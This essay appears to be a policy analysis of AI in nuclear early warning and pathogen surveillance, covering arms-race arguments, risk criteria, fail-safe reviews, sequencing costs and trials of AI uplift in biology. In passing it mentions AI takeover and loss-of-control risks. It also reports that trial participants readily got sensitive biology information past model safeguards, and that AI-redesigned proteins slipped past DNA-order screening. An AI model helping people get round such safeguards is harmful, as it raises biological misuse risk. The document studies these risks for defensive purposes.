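Bessent's version extends beyond nuclear weapons to all major military operations. But its clearest commitment concerns starting an operation, and it doesn't specifically cover the warnings that might lead to one. The two countries could discuss this gap in the regular dialogue on AI they agreed to in September, along with a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Separate UN talks ended in November with a commitment to develop rules for autonomous weapons by 2028, as Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports. Those rules would concern weapons, so they might not affect warning software.

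### Defence as a reason to build stronger models

Critics of an AI race accept that a stronger model might help defenders, but deny that this is a good reason to build it sooner. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue against the view that a country should hurry to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before its rivals do. They define AGI as AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. They discuss national security in general, but their reasoning also applies to a government that wants stronger models for its warning systems.

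They argue that a country in a race gives up some safety for speed, and that this increases several catastrophic risks. They call a risk catastrophic if it threatens at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. Their list has five entries:

- AI systems with the wrong goals take power from humans.
- A person or group uses AGI to dominate the world.
- A country attacks a rival to stop it from getting AGI first.
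- Rapid disruptions accumulate until society breaks down.
- People gradually hand over so much to AI that they lose control.

These risks rest on different assumptions, so a reader who doubts one still has reason to worry about the others. If the five risks were independent and each had a 3% chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%.

A better monitor offers limited benefit against these risks because it protects only the places equipped to use it, while the capability behind it can spread to anyone who steals the model, builds an equivalent or downloads an open one. Rendall and colleagues add that an adversary could use AI to attack nuclear command and control. An AI race might also make war more likely, because AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and each side could misjudge the other's strength.

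The usual reply is that rivals will build the models anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out this reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma between two countries. A country gets 4 points if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. Each country therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would do better if both held back than if both raced.

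Only the order of the numbers matters, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute that order because racing endangers the winner too. If racing alone is worth 2.5 points instead of 4, a country does better by holding back when its rival does. It should still race if its rival is certain to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be justified then, but they consider such certainty implausible and think each country can influence what the other does. Rendall and colleagues add that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are wrong about China, the argument for American restraint is much weaker.

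This objection applies to decisions that speed up the arrival of stronger models, such as public funding for frontier development or exemptions from safety rules. It applies only weakly to using existing models, unless paying for them helps finance the next one.

### Human error, the cost of delay and verification

Supporters of AI in nuclear warning reply that people misread warnings too. Messmer and Higgins largely agree, and both think AI could give leaders more time in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues accept that advanced AI might be less prone to the emotions and mental limits that distort human decisions. But they warn that AI short of superintelligence might overlook things that people grasp intuitively. For example, in 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov dismissed a computer's false alarm partly because he thought the United States was unlikely to attack with only five missiles.

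Human error is therefore a reason to look for help, but it does not show that AI would help. To improve on a human operator, the software would have to catch some of the operator's mistakes, and the operator would have to catch some of the software's. Kimball, by contrast, does not want to add computer errors to the existing danger that the few people who can order a nuclear strike may behave irrationally. His objection holds only if AI adds more errors than it prevents.

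Keeping AI out can also lead to deaths. If cases in an outbreak double every five days, they grow about 2.6-fold in a week, so a health agency that rejects a tool that could give a week's extra warning may face a much larger outbreak. People who object only to AI in nuclear assessment can accept this point and support AI in outbreak warning. Critics of an AI race have a harder time avoiding the harms of going without AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge the argument that AGI might cure diseases and that sooner would be better.

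Suppose AGI would save 5 million lives a year, so that delaying it by a year would lead to 5 million more deaths. Counting only deaths, the delay would break even if it reduced the chance of a catastrophe that kills 100 million people by five percentage points, or the chance of one that kills all 8 billion people alive by about 0.06 points. Nobody has measured any of these quantities. Supporters of faster development also doubt that delay would reduce the risk much, because safety researchers may need very capable models to study and to help with their work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that a race would make safety research less likely to succeed.

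A ban on warning software would be hard to verify. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) contrast AI with nuclear weapons, which inspectors can check by physical measurement. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, inspectors used neutron readings to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. No comparable test exists for AI systems. Warning software would be especially hard to check, because states keep their warning systems secret and could delete a program before an inspection and reinstall it afterwards. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control, and they discuss measures based on openness and cooperation instead of fixed limits. Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to report regularly to an international group of experts on the AI tools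 they use.

A state that keeps AI out of threat assessment protects itself from false alarms its own AI might raise, whether or not it can verify that its rivals do the same. Verification matters when a state fears that a rival is automating faster, because a promise that nobody can check would do little to ease that fear.

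## The case for deciding each use separately

On the third view, "AI monitoring" covers too many uses to accept or reject as a whole. A program that notices a failing radar component and one that advises a president how to answer an attack may belong to the same warning system but have little else in common. In February 2026, more than 60 specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and national security discussed such uses at a meeting in Washington. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that participants found the division into pro-AI and anti-AI camps unhelpful, partly because some components of the nuclear system already use AI. They preferred to judge the risk only after establishing which software someone wants to use, for what function and with what role for people.

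### Differential technology development

The older idea of differential technology development gives a reason for making such distinctions. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom argues that a technology with large commercial potential is hard to ban, that any ban will leak, and that for the most dangerous technologies a single leak could be enough to cause a catastrophe. He therefore suggests influencing the order in which technologies arrive, by slowing dangerous ones and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. In biology he would speed up vaccines, sensors and diagnostics, and delay biological weapons. He counts a development that helps attack and defence equally as "neutral" for security, unless a responsible country gets it first.

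Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into advice for funders and regulators. They propose looking across a whole set of technologies for chances to reduce a specific risk by changing which arrives first. This requires two abilities: anticipating what a technology will do, and affecting when it arrives. They find that both are sometimes possible, and they offer the approach as one way to generate policies, which then need wider scrutiny. Their announcement of the paper, *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, defines four categories:

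- Risk-increasing technologies harm society, either insidiously or because they could cause a catastrophe.
- Safety technologies reduce the harm by modifying a risk-increasing technology.
- Defensive technologies reduce the risk without modifying the technology that causes it.
- Substitute technologies provide similar benefits with less risk.

Anders Sandberg, one of the paper's authors, gives examples in a later chapter, *Differential Technology Development*. He classes the code locks on nuclear weapons as a safety technology, seat belts as a defensive technology, and clean energy as a substitute for fossil fuels.

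Most monitors are defensive by these definitions. A wastewater sampler does not affect the tools someone might use to make a pathogen, but it shortens the time a pathogen can spread unnoticed. Screening DNA orders is closer to a safety technology, because it changes what a supplier will make. A narrow classifier is a substitute if an agency would otherwise have used a general biology model for the same job. Agencies can easily overlook substitutes when a vendor presents its model as the only option.

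Sandberg expects the approach to work best when a protective technology acts directly on the problem and people can assess its effects by clear criteria. He expects it to work less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are varied and hard to predict. This is a serious limit on applying the approach to frontier models, which are general-purpose.

Even for simpler technologies, people disagree about what counts as defensive. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, gives the example of a missile shield, which protects a country but may also make it more willing to strike first, because it has less to fear from retaliation. He also notes that Bostrom's 2002 paper recommended getting superintelligence early to help against other dangers, such as nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now call superintelligence protective. He wants independent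 evaluators with diverse views to reassess such classifications regularly.

Both difficulties are smaller when people judge a particular use rather than the technology as a whole. Nobody can say in general whether language models favour attackers or defenders, but the staff of a radar station can predict fairly well what will happen if its fault detector is wrong.

### Four criteria

Four criteria recur in the proposals for judging separate uses, although no single source lists them together.

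Uses differ in how fast people act on the output and whether they can undo what they did. The Federation of American Scientists would begin with uses where the consequences of failure are manageable. A panellist at its roundtable added that slowness can prevent escalation because it gives diplomats time to talk. A tool that speeds up a nuclear decision may therefore do harm even when its output is correct.

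People also need a way to check whether the output is accurate, either by testing the model on past cases of the same kind or by finding out afterwards what was true. Participants at the roundtable called AI models "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others, so a high score on a general test is weak evidence that a model will do a particular job well.

The third criterion, usefulness to an attacker, follows from Bostrom's remark about neutral developments. Tools that find software flaws can help both attackers and defenders, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats the net effect of defensive AI as an open question. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) says a key question for such dual-use tools is whether defenders can use them before harmful uses spread. The answer can change within months as similar tools become available to everyone.

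Finally, a tool is safer if the system works without it, because staff can then switch it off when they suspect a fault or an attack. Whether the system works without the tool can also change, since an agency that trusts a tool may stop training people to do the work by hand.

Applied to four uses, the criteria give quite different results:

| Use | Speed and reversibility of the response | Can people check it? | Usefulness to an attacker | Does the system work without it? |
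|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a faulty radar sensor | Hours or days; easy to undo | Yes, by inspecting the sensor | Low | Yes, with routine maintenance |
| Recommending a response to a launch | Minutes; possibly impossible to undo | Hardly, because there are no real cases | Low, but a prime target for deception | Yes, unless leaders come to depend on it |
| Sorting flagged genetic sequences | Hours or days; laboratory tests come before most action | Mostly, by expert review and further tests | Low for a narrow tool, higher for a general biology model | Yes, but with a backlog |
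| Searching software for vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker can use) | Days or weeks; usually possible to undo | Mostly, by reproducing the flaw on a test machine | High | Yes, but it finds fewer flaws |

The response recommender shows why nobody should simply add up the scores. It would be of little help to someone building a weapon, and the president could do without it, but it is the most dangerous of the four uses. Nobody can check its advice or undo the action that follows, which is reason enough to refuse it.

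The fault detector is the easiest to accept, and the Federation of American Scientists lists maintenance among the applications to try first. Its safety still depends on how the station connects it. A mistake wastes an afternoon if a technician inspects the radar after each alert. But software that can disconnect a radar by itself could mistakenly remove, during a crisis, one of the two kinds of sensor that have to confirm an attack.

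When AI screens genetic sequences, the choice of tool matters more than the task, because only a model with weakened safeguards would add much to the risk of misuse. Reviewers will notice when the software flags a harmless sequence, but they will miss a dangerous one it dismisses unless they regularly check a sample of the dismissed sequences.

Searching for vulnerabilities raises the hardest problem of timing. The Federation counts it as a lower-risk use within the nuclear system, which is reasonable when an operator searches its own software and can repair what it finds. Because outsiders can use the same tool, *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) sets out three ways to handle AI cyber capabilities: promote access, manage it or deny it by default. Another response is faster repair, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes quicker patching among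 its priorities for cyber misuse, along with AI tools that favour defenders. Both are forms of differential technology development, because a tool that repairs flaws helps defenders more than one that only finds them.

### Proposed procedures

*Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, a June 2025 policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, gives the most specific procedure for nuclear systems. It proposes a standard framework for assessing AI in the American warhead stockpile and in the nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) network, which has more than 200 components. Strategic Command would write the framework with three Pentagon bodies and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads. The Pentagon's chief AI office would then apply it with Strategic Command.

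For the assessment, testers could measure how often a model confabulates, or confidently presents false content, on the kind of data it would handle in use. They could watch operators use it while tired, distracted or under pressure, to see how readily they defer to it. They could also simulate attacks on the system and observe how both the software and its operators behave.

Oversight would be stricter where a failure could lead to escalation. Software that models how warheads age carries less operational risk than software for early warning or decision support, although a poorly secured model could still leak weapons data.

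Watching tired operators may be the most valuable of these tests, because automation bias appears only when people work with a tool. But the memo sets no pass marks, so officials could run every test and still approve a poor product. It also focuses on generative AI, though it notes that early-warning sensors already contain simpler kinds. For a simple classifier, the false-alarm rate matters more than confabulation. The Federation's 2026 report adds tests for false alarms and for drift, a change in a model's performance over time.

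In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) suggest that nuclear-armed states identify which attributes of AI they find destabilising, and then consider how each would affect different command functions. National regulators could sort military AI into risk levels and set stricter duties for the higher levels, as the European Union's AI Act does for civilian systems. A shutdown mechanism could stop a system that was about to cause an unintended escalation.

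The SIPRI researchers also propose an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems, such as uncrewed vehicles that carry warheads. The ban might have to include vehicles that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, because states could otherwise relabel banned systems. Their other proposals include hotlines for incidents that involve AI and national declarations of how each state intends to use AI.

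The ban may be the easiest of these to agree on, since the researchers believe no such weapon is yet in operation. It would not cover warning software, but the risk levels would. The shutdown mechanism would help with a monitor only if the staff could work without the monitor. Otherwise, in a crisis, they would have to choose between a tool they distrust and no warning at all.

Su and colleagues want any fail-safe review to consider AI failures. In a fail-safe review, independent experts periodically examine a country's nuclear weapons and related systems for ways accident, mistake or unauthorised action could lead to a weapon being used. Isabelle Williams called for a new generation of these reviews, designed with AI in mind, in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026), published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation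 that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers.

Williams shares the concern that human control may mean little if decision-makers rely on AI-produced assessments, and adds that AI could speed up events so much that people need it to keep pace. Suppose an officer has three minutes to approve an assessment that software has drawn from 40 sources. The officer has no time to examine even a few of them, so the approval adds little information. Human approval should therefore not qualify a use for a lower risk level unless the person has enough time and some independent evidence.

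Williams also warns that earlier reviews relied on assumptions that may no longer hold: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central and that engineers can test a technology adequately. AI also influences nuclear decisions from outside the command system, through intelligence analysis and cyber operations. An inventory limited to NC3 software would miss a language model that summarised intelligence for the president's advisers.

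### When a permitted use expands

Critics can object that a use rarely stays as narrow as it was at approval. The radar fault detector might at first report only broken parts. Engineers then make a small change so that it also scores each sensor's reliability. Operators start to discount warnings from low-scoring sensors, and after a year someone adds the scores to the display that shows whether an attack is under way. The detector now influences threat assessment, although nobody approved it for that.

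The Federation of American Scientists calls this function creep and proposes "firebreaks" against it. A support tool would need a new review, new tests and a new policy decision before it could take on a riskier function. These steps would catch a formal change of purpose, such as the new display, but might miss the operators' change of habit, which involves no new software. Reviewers would have to look at how people use a tool as well as what its documents permit.

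Institutional pressure may also weaken the rules. The Federation notes that the Pentagon has adopted an "AI-first" strategy and describes adoption as a race. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI developers have borrowed the vocabulary of safety engineering to support claims that nobody can verify, and that this weakens the thresholds at which engineers would reject a military system. The code locks on nuclear weapons are a discouraging precedent. Sandberg notes that the armed forces took years to install the locks after they became mandatory, and cites a report that the codes may have been deliberately set to all zeros.

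A complete ban would treat any AI in the system as a violation, which seems simpler to enforce, but it would first require removing the simple AI already in early-warning sensors or defining it as something else. The case-by-case approach can also include fixed prohibitions. The Federation would never let AI exercise launch authority, and a ban on software that recommends a nuclear response would fit the criteria equally well. Fixed rules make most sense for the few uses where one mistaken approval could be disastrous, with case-by-case review for the rest.

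Separate reviews have another weakness that firebreaks do not address. Williams observes that AI interacts across nuclear systems, unlike a discrete piece of hardware. Ten tools might each pass their own tests while all depending on the same model or data. Someone therefore also has to review the whole system, which is an argument for adding fail-safe reviews to the approval of individual tools.

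### Reviewing secret systems

Outsiders can examine many biological and cyber tools, as SecureBio did when it found a gap in the safeguards of an OpenAI model, but they cannot examine nuclear warning software because governments keep its details secret. A state may say it has assessed every use of AI and rejected the dangerous ones, but neither its citizens nor its rivals can tell whether the assessment was sound.

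Supporters of fail-safe reviews answer that a review can be independent without being public. The European Leadership Network's *Guarding the unthinkable* (2025) recommends that each nuclear-armed state hold regular internal reviews, conducted by people independent of those who run the systems. Such reviews also avoid the problem of verification. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* points out that a state can carry one out without negotiating or reaching an agreement with other states.

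Congress ordered an independent review of US nuclear fail-safes in 2022, and the reviewers finished in 2024 and briefed Congress, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews*. This shows that legislators can demand an examination of secret systems and hear the results. But the law had the secretary of defence, who heads the department under review, set it up, according to the European Leadership Network's *Global nuclear fail safe meeting summaries and related documents*. The review also ended before today's frontier models existed.

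Non-governmental groups have since held workshops on such reviews with experts from China, France, the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan. Workshops can spread the method, but each government still decides whether to conduct a review and whether to act on the findings.

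## Does AI find outbreaks sooner than it helps cause them?

Outsiders can examine outbreak monitoring far more easily than nuclear warning, because the groups that do it publish their methods, costs and results. So far AI has helped these groups process genetic data with fewer people, but much of the delay in finding outbreaks comes from steps that AI hardly affects. There is good evidence that AI helps untrained people with the computer work of making a pathogen. The evidence that it helps them with laboratory work is much weaker, although the largest trial used models from mid-2025.

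### From sample to warning

Sampling city sewage covers the most people for the least effort, since one treatment plant may serve a million. But sewage mixes human viruses with stormwater, farm waste and microbes that grow in the pipes. Aircraft waste comes from fewer people, but they are long-distance travellers who could carry a new virus to another continent within a day. It may also be easier to analyse. In a joint study with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), SecureBio found that human viruses made up a much larger share of the genetic material in aircraft waste than in city sewage. *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses* (McLaren, 2026) explains that this matters because detection can depend more on how much other microbes obscure the virus than on whom a programme samples.

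Nasal swabs take more work because field staff have to approach people one at a time. SecureBio had collected more than 16,000 in Boston by March 2026 and recovered near-complete genomes of many cold and flu viruses from them.

No single kind of sample suits every virus. *Multimodal genomic surveillance for respiratory pathogens at four U.S. international airports* (O'Connor, 2026) compared air samples with aircraft waste, travellers' swabs and national clinical data. The share of air samples containing influenza A tracked the clinical data closely (a correlation of 0.86) and aircraft waste less closely (0.48). There was no significant correlation for the COVID-19 virus, which was found in 98.3% of the air samples. A test that is almost always positive is little help in judging whether an outbreak is growing.

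Next, a laboratory tests the sample. A PCR test looks for a chosen virus by matching short stretches of its genetic code. The Center for Health Security (2026), a research group at Johns Hopkins University, places PCR and metagenomic sequencing at opposite ends of a spectrum. PCR is simple but finds only what someone thought to look for. Metagenomic sequencing can also find unknown organisms, but it has been slower and usually more expensive. The UK Health Security Agency has tested English sewage for polio for four years and is now using £3 million of new funding to expand a programme that checks one sample for many pathogens, according to its *Sewage detectives* (2026).

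Targeted tests can fail even on a familiar disease. *Genotype-Specific Detection of Measles Virus Using Wastewater Surveillance* (Shafer, 2026) describes two unrelated measles cases in Wisconsin in February 2026. One of the most widely used American PCR tests detected the first patient's virus in sewage before local officials knew of the case, and they acted on the result. The same test missed the second patient's virus because it could not detect that variant. Two other tests found it, and the developers of the test that missed it have since modified their test. SecureBio's *Metagenomics* describes a similar problem from 2020, when a mutation prevented some COVID-19 tests from detecting one of the genes they targeted.

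If the laboratory sequences the sample instead, software compares each read, or sequenced fragment, with the genomes of known organisms. It flags reads that might matter, and reviewers discard false matches. Ideally, a second laboratory test confirms the finding. Health officials then decide whether to warn doctors, trace contacts or offer vaccines.

AI can speed up flagging and review, which also reduces the need for skilled staff, one of the obstacles to sequencing wastewater that Psomopoulos (2026) lists. It does much less to speed up the other steps. Someone still has to collect the sample, the sequencing machine still takes time to run, and infected people do not shed virus any earlier.

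### How many people catch the virus first

How early sequencing can find a virus depends largely on how much sequencing a laboratory does. Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues estimated this relationship in *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses* (*The Lancet Microbe*). They matched 481 wastewater samples from four earlier projects in California, Ohio and Copenhagen with estimates of how many local people had each of 11 viruses at the time. They then used a statistical model to estimate the share of sequencing reads that would come from each virus at a given level of infection.

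Let *r* be the share of reads that come from a virus in a week when 1% of people catch it. Let *K* be the number of virus reads that counts as a detection, and *C* the percentage of people who have caught the virus by then. The number of reads that a laboratory needs each week is roughly:

*n* = *K* / (*r* × *C*)

Grimm and colleagues mostly set *K* at 100. For the COVID-19 virus, *r* ranged from about 4 in 10 billion in the Ohio data to 2,400 in 10 billion in one Californian project. Detecting the virus by the time 1% of people had caught it would therefore take about 400 million to 260 billion reads a week. Detecting it at 0.01% would take a hundred times as many.

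The 1% and 0.01% are targets that the researchers chose, not predictions of when a monitor would notice an outbreak. An agency can have either if it pays for enough sequencing. These are the estimated yearly costs at a single site, for a virus like the one that causes COVID-19:

| Source of the data | Untargeted, 1% infected | Untargeted, 0.01% infected | Enriched, 1% infected | Enriched, 0.01% infected |
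|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern California | $144,000 | $1.98 million | $69,100 | $69,100 |
| Southern California | $271,000 | $7.87 million | $101,000 | $287,000 |
| Ohio | $11.8 million | Over $1 billion | No data | No data |

Enrichment uses molecular probes to pull chosen viruses out of the sample before sequencing. It makes early detection affordable, but only for those viruses, and it may make the system worse at finding unexpected ones. Without enrichment, viruses that spread through faeces are cheaper to find. For norovirus, a common stomach bug, detection at 1% without enrichment cost between $52,200 and $141,000.

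If infections double every five days in a city of a million people, an outbreak takes about 33 days to grow from 100 infections (0.01% of residents) to 10,000 (1%). So untargeted sequencing could give a month's extra warning of a COVID-like virus, for an additional $2 million to $8 million a year at a site like the Californian ones.

These figures cover laboratory processing and sequencing, but not the people who interpret the results. They come from samples taken between 2020 and 2022. The estimated share of reads from the same virus differed about a thousandfold between projects, probably because of differences in sewers and laboratory methods, so an agency should test its own site before relying on these figures. SecureBio has used the estimates to assess a possible national system, according to SecureBio's *Our Research on Wastewater Sequencing Sensitivity Now in The Lancet Microbe*.

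### What AI review has changed

SecureBio belongs to CASPER, a coalition of American laboratories that had published 1.3 trillion sequencing reads by March 2026. SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning* presents the coalition as a basis for monitoring many cities at once. Frontier models review the reads that SecureBio flags, using notes from its software, a tool that searches known sequences, and a marking guide. The models handle the clear-cut cases, which SecureBio says has cut human reviewers' work by about 80%.

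If human review used to take one day out of seven, cutting it by 80% would bring warnings less than a day sooner. The larger gain is that the same staff can now handle about five times as many flags. A laboratory can then sequence more deeply without overwhelming its reviewers, although it still has to pay for the sequencing. For a warning system, the hours saved matter less than how often the models dismiss a read that an expert would have pursued, which SecureBio did not report.

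The coalition's fastest result so far took seven days. It collected a sample on 9 March 2026, and a local health agency heard on 16 March that the sample contained measles. SecureBio thinks it can cut the time to five days, and eventually to three with a lot more money. At the same rate of growth, a warning after three days instead of seven would come when 43% fewer people were infected. Saving those four days would be useful, but deeper sequencing could save much more time, about a month.

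CASPER had detected measles 21 times by then. In the first case, it picked up one infected person in an area of more than a million people. That proportion is a hundredth of the stricter target that Grimm and colleagues used, so sequencing can sometimes do far better than their averages suggest. But nobody knows how often CASPER misses measles, and SecureBio acknowledges that it would have to count the missed cases to find out. The 21 detections would be a hit rate of 84% if measles was present at the monitored sites on 25 occasions, but 10% if it was present on 210.

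Other groups report early finds too. Lungfish Science (2026) says its sequencing found measles in the wastewater of two states before anyone had reported a case there. Biobot Analytics, a wastewater monitoring company, used an enrichment panel for more than 3,000 viruses to sequence 579 samples during the 2026 World Cup. The samples came from 14 American sites that together serve about 14 million people. *A National Viral Radar for a Global Mass Gathering* (Matus and Harrison, 2026), the company's own account, reports that it found measles in places with and without reported cases, and no Ebola or similar virus. In Houston, its COVID-19 signal closely tracked emergency department visits.

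Biobot also found rubella at one site. The level stayed flat, whereas an outbreak would normally grow or fade, and the sequence matched a vaccine or laboratory strain. The company then discovered a facility working with rubella proteins in the area the sewer served. All the evidence pointed to the facility, but Biobot could not confirm the source because it had no validated PCR test for rubella in wastewater. More AI would not have helped much without that test.

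### Earlier tools that read the internet

The hope that software could find outbreaks early predates sewage sequencing. Google Flu Trends, which started in 2008, estimated flu levels from people's Google searches. Search data was available immediately, while official figures took a week or two. But the service missed the first wave of the 2009 flu pandemic, which came in spring, outside the flu season its model was based on. In the winter of 2012–13, it estimated roughly twice as many flu-related doctor visits as the CDC did. Healthy people also search for flu when it is in the news, and search habits change. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

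BlueDot, a Canadian company, did better with a simpler task. Its software scans news reports in many languages for unusual illness, and its analysts check what it finds. It warned clients about the pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. ProMED, a mailing list run by human experts, had circulated a report on the cases the day before, so the software was fast but not clearly faster than people. The warning was public for a month before the World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, and most governments did little in that time.

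Sewage sequencing avoids the main weakness of Google Flu Trends because it measures the virus rather than people's interest in it. It has no advantage over BlueDot when officials are slow to act.

### Trials of help for novices

Researchers have measured uplift both at a computer and at a laboratory bench, with very different results.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments. Some could use several frontier models, and the comparison group had only the internet. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had also answered four of the question sets without AI, and the novices with AI beat them on three. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which somewhat favors the novices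 in this comparison. The models working alone often did better than the people using them. Almost 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 77 used the internet and frontier models with their safety filters switched off, and the other 76 people used only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants worked without guidance on tasks that stood in for the work of producing a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core tasks.

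The AI group did slightly better on parts of the work. More of its members succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), and they did so about six days sooner. The group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore consistent both with AI giving no benefit and with AI doubling the success rate.

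So few people finished that the trial could have detected only a very large effect on completion. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the actual rates, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Others had also expected novices to do better. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction, along with 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The forecast success rates were 12% without AI and 27% with it.

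Before the trial, many people relied on test scores. One of the trial's researchers, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, recalls that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. The usual explanation for the gap between test scores and the trial's results is tacit knowledge, meaning skills people learn by doing, such as keeping a steady hand and recognising healthy cells. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits that explanation.

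But bad advice from the AI was also to blame. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and AI conversations from one of the tasks. The original analysis implied that 56 people in the AI group had started the bench work with a correct plan, and only 12 of them succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had a plan that could have worked. Among those with a workable plan, the success rate at the bench was as high as 41%, so lack of manual skill was a smaller obstacle than it had seemed. They also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the earlier models' mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions.

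A repeat of the trial with current models might therefore find more uplift. It would still omit much of what an attacker has to do, because Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and did not ask anyone to complete a whole project.

Trials with novices are also weak evidence about people who already have some training. A former official told Axios that AI helps people with limited experience carry out experiments with a better chance of success (*A convergence of biological risks*, 2026). Such people can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used its Claude models for worrying biological research. The company blocked them, though no law required it to (Gounder, *Anthropic report*, 2026). These cases show that the problem is not confined to novices, but five cases at one company cannot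 show how common it is.

### Designed viruses and DNA orders

Specialised biology models can also produce designs that no person has thought of. A team led by Brian Hie of Stanford University and the Arc Institute used two such models to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. The team built 285 of the designs, and 16 produced working viruses, according to research published in *Science* in August 2026. Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026) reports that some of these viruses killed bacteria better than a natural phage, and that a mixture of them overcame bacteria that had become resistant to that phage. This could lead to treatments for infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

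The designed viruses attack only the bacterium *E. coli*, and the team did not train its model on viruses that infect plants or animals. But Scientific American points out that these precautions were largely voluntary. The experiment shows that AI can design a simple virus that works, but not that it could design a working virus that spreads between people. Experts also still had to do a lot of laboratory work to build and test the designs.

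Anyone who turns a digital design into a real organism needs DNA, and most people would order it from a supplier. Many suppliers use software to compare orders with lists of dangerous sequences. In 2025, researchers including Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, found that AI-redesigned proteins could get past most of this software. They worked with its developers on an update before publishing. Even after the update, an average of 3% of the potentially dangerous sequences got past four common screening tools, according to Live Science's *AI can now be used to design brand-new viruses*. The researchers left the sensitive data out of the paper, and a separate organisation decides who may see it.

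This is one of the better outcomes in the field, because defenders found the gap first and closed most of it. A supplier that catches the other 97% also learns who placed the order. A redesigned protein that passes the software may not work, so it isn't necessarily dangerous. The larger gap is that suppliers can choose not to screen, which is why Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University, commenting on the phage research in *Science*, called for a legal requirement to do so.

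### Could a designed pathogen escape detection?

A monitor would probably have detected the AI-designed phages, because they are more than 90% similar to known viruses and many of their fragments would still look familiar. The redesigned proteins are a more worrying precedent, because outbreak software that matches sequences has the same basic weakness as the software that screens DNA orders. Outbreak software does have one advantage, which is that an infected city's sewage contains fragments of the whole virus, while a DNA supplier may see an order for only a single gene. It is much harder to make every part of a virus unfamiliar and still have it spread.

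PCR tests and enrichment panels are the most likely to miss a newly designed virus. The Wisconsin test missed even a measles variant that had evolved naturally. Untargeted sequencing would record fragments of an unfamiliar virus, but software or a person would then have to notice them. In the projects that Grimm and colleagues analysed, viruses known to infect humans accounted for only about 3 to 18 reads per million. Biobot recognised the rubella it found as a laboratory strain because the sequence matched one on record, but a newly designed virus would have no such match.

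Some researchers are therefore working on software that looks for any genetic sequence that is becoming more common. While infections double every five days, a new virus's share of the reads should keep rising week after week, and few harmless things in sewage do that. This method would work equally well on natural and designed viruses. But it needs several weeks of data, and three weeks of such growth multiplies the number of infections by about 18. Doctors might have noticed the outbreak themselves by then, so this kind of monitoring would be most valuable for an infection that spreads for weeks before anyone feels ill.

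### What would settle the question

The evidence so far suggests that sequencing with AI finds outbreaks somewhat more cheaply, and perhaps a little sooner, than the same sequencing without it. AI also makes parts of planning a biological attack easier for untrained people, but nobody has shown that it enables them to produce a dangerous virus. Health agencies can use AI review now, because that decision is mostly separate from the harder one of whether to release more capable biology models.

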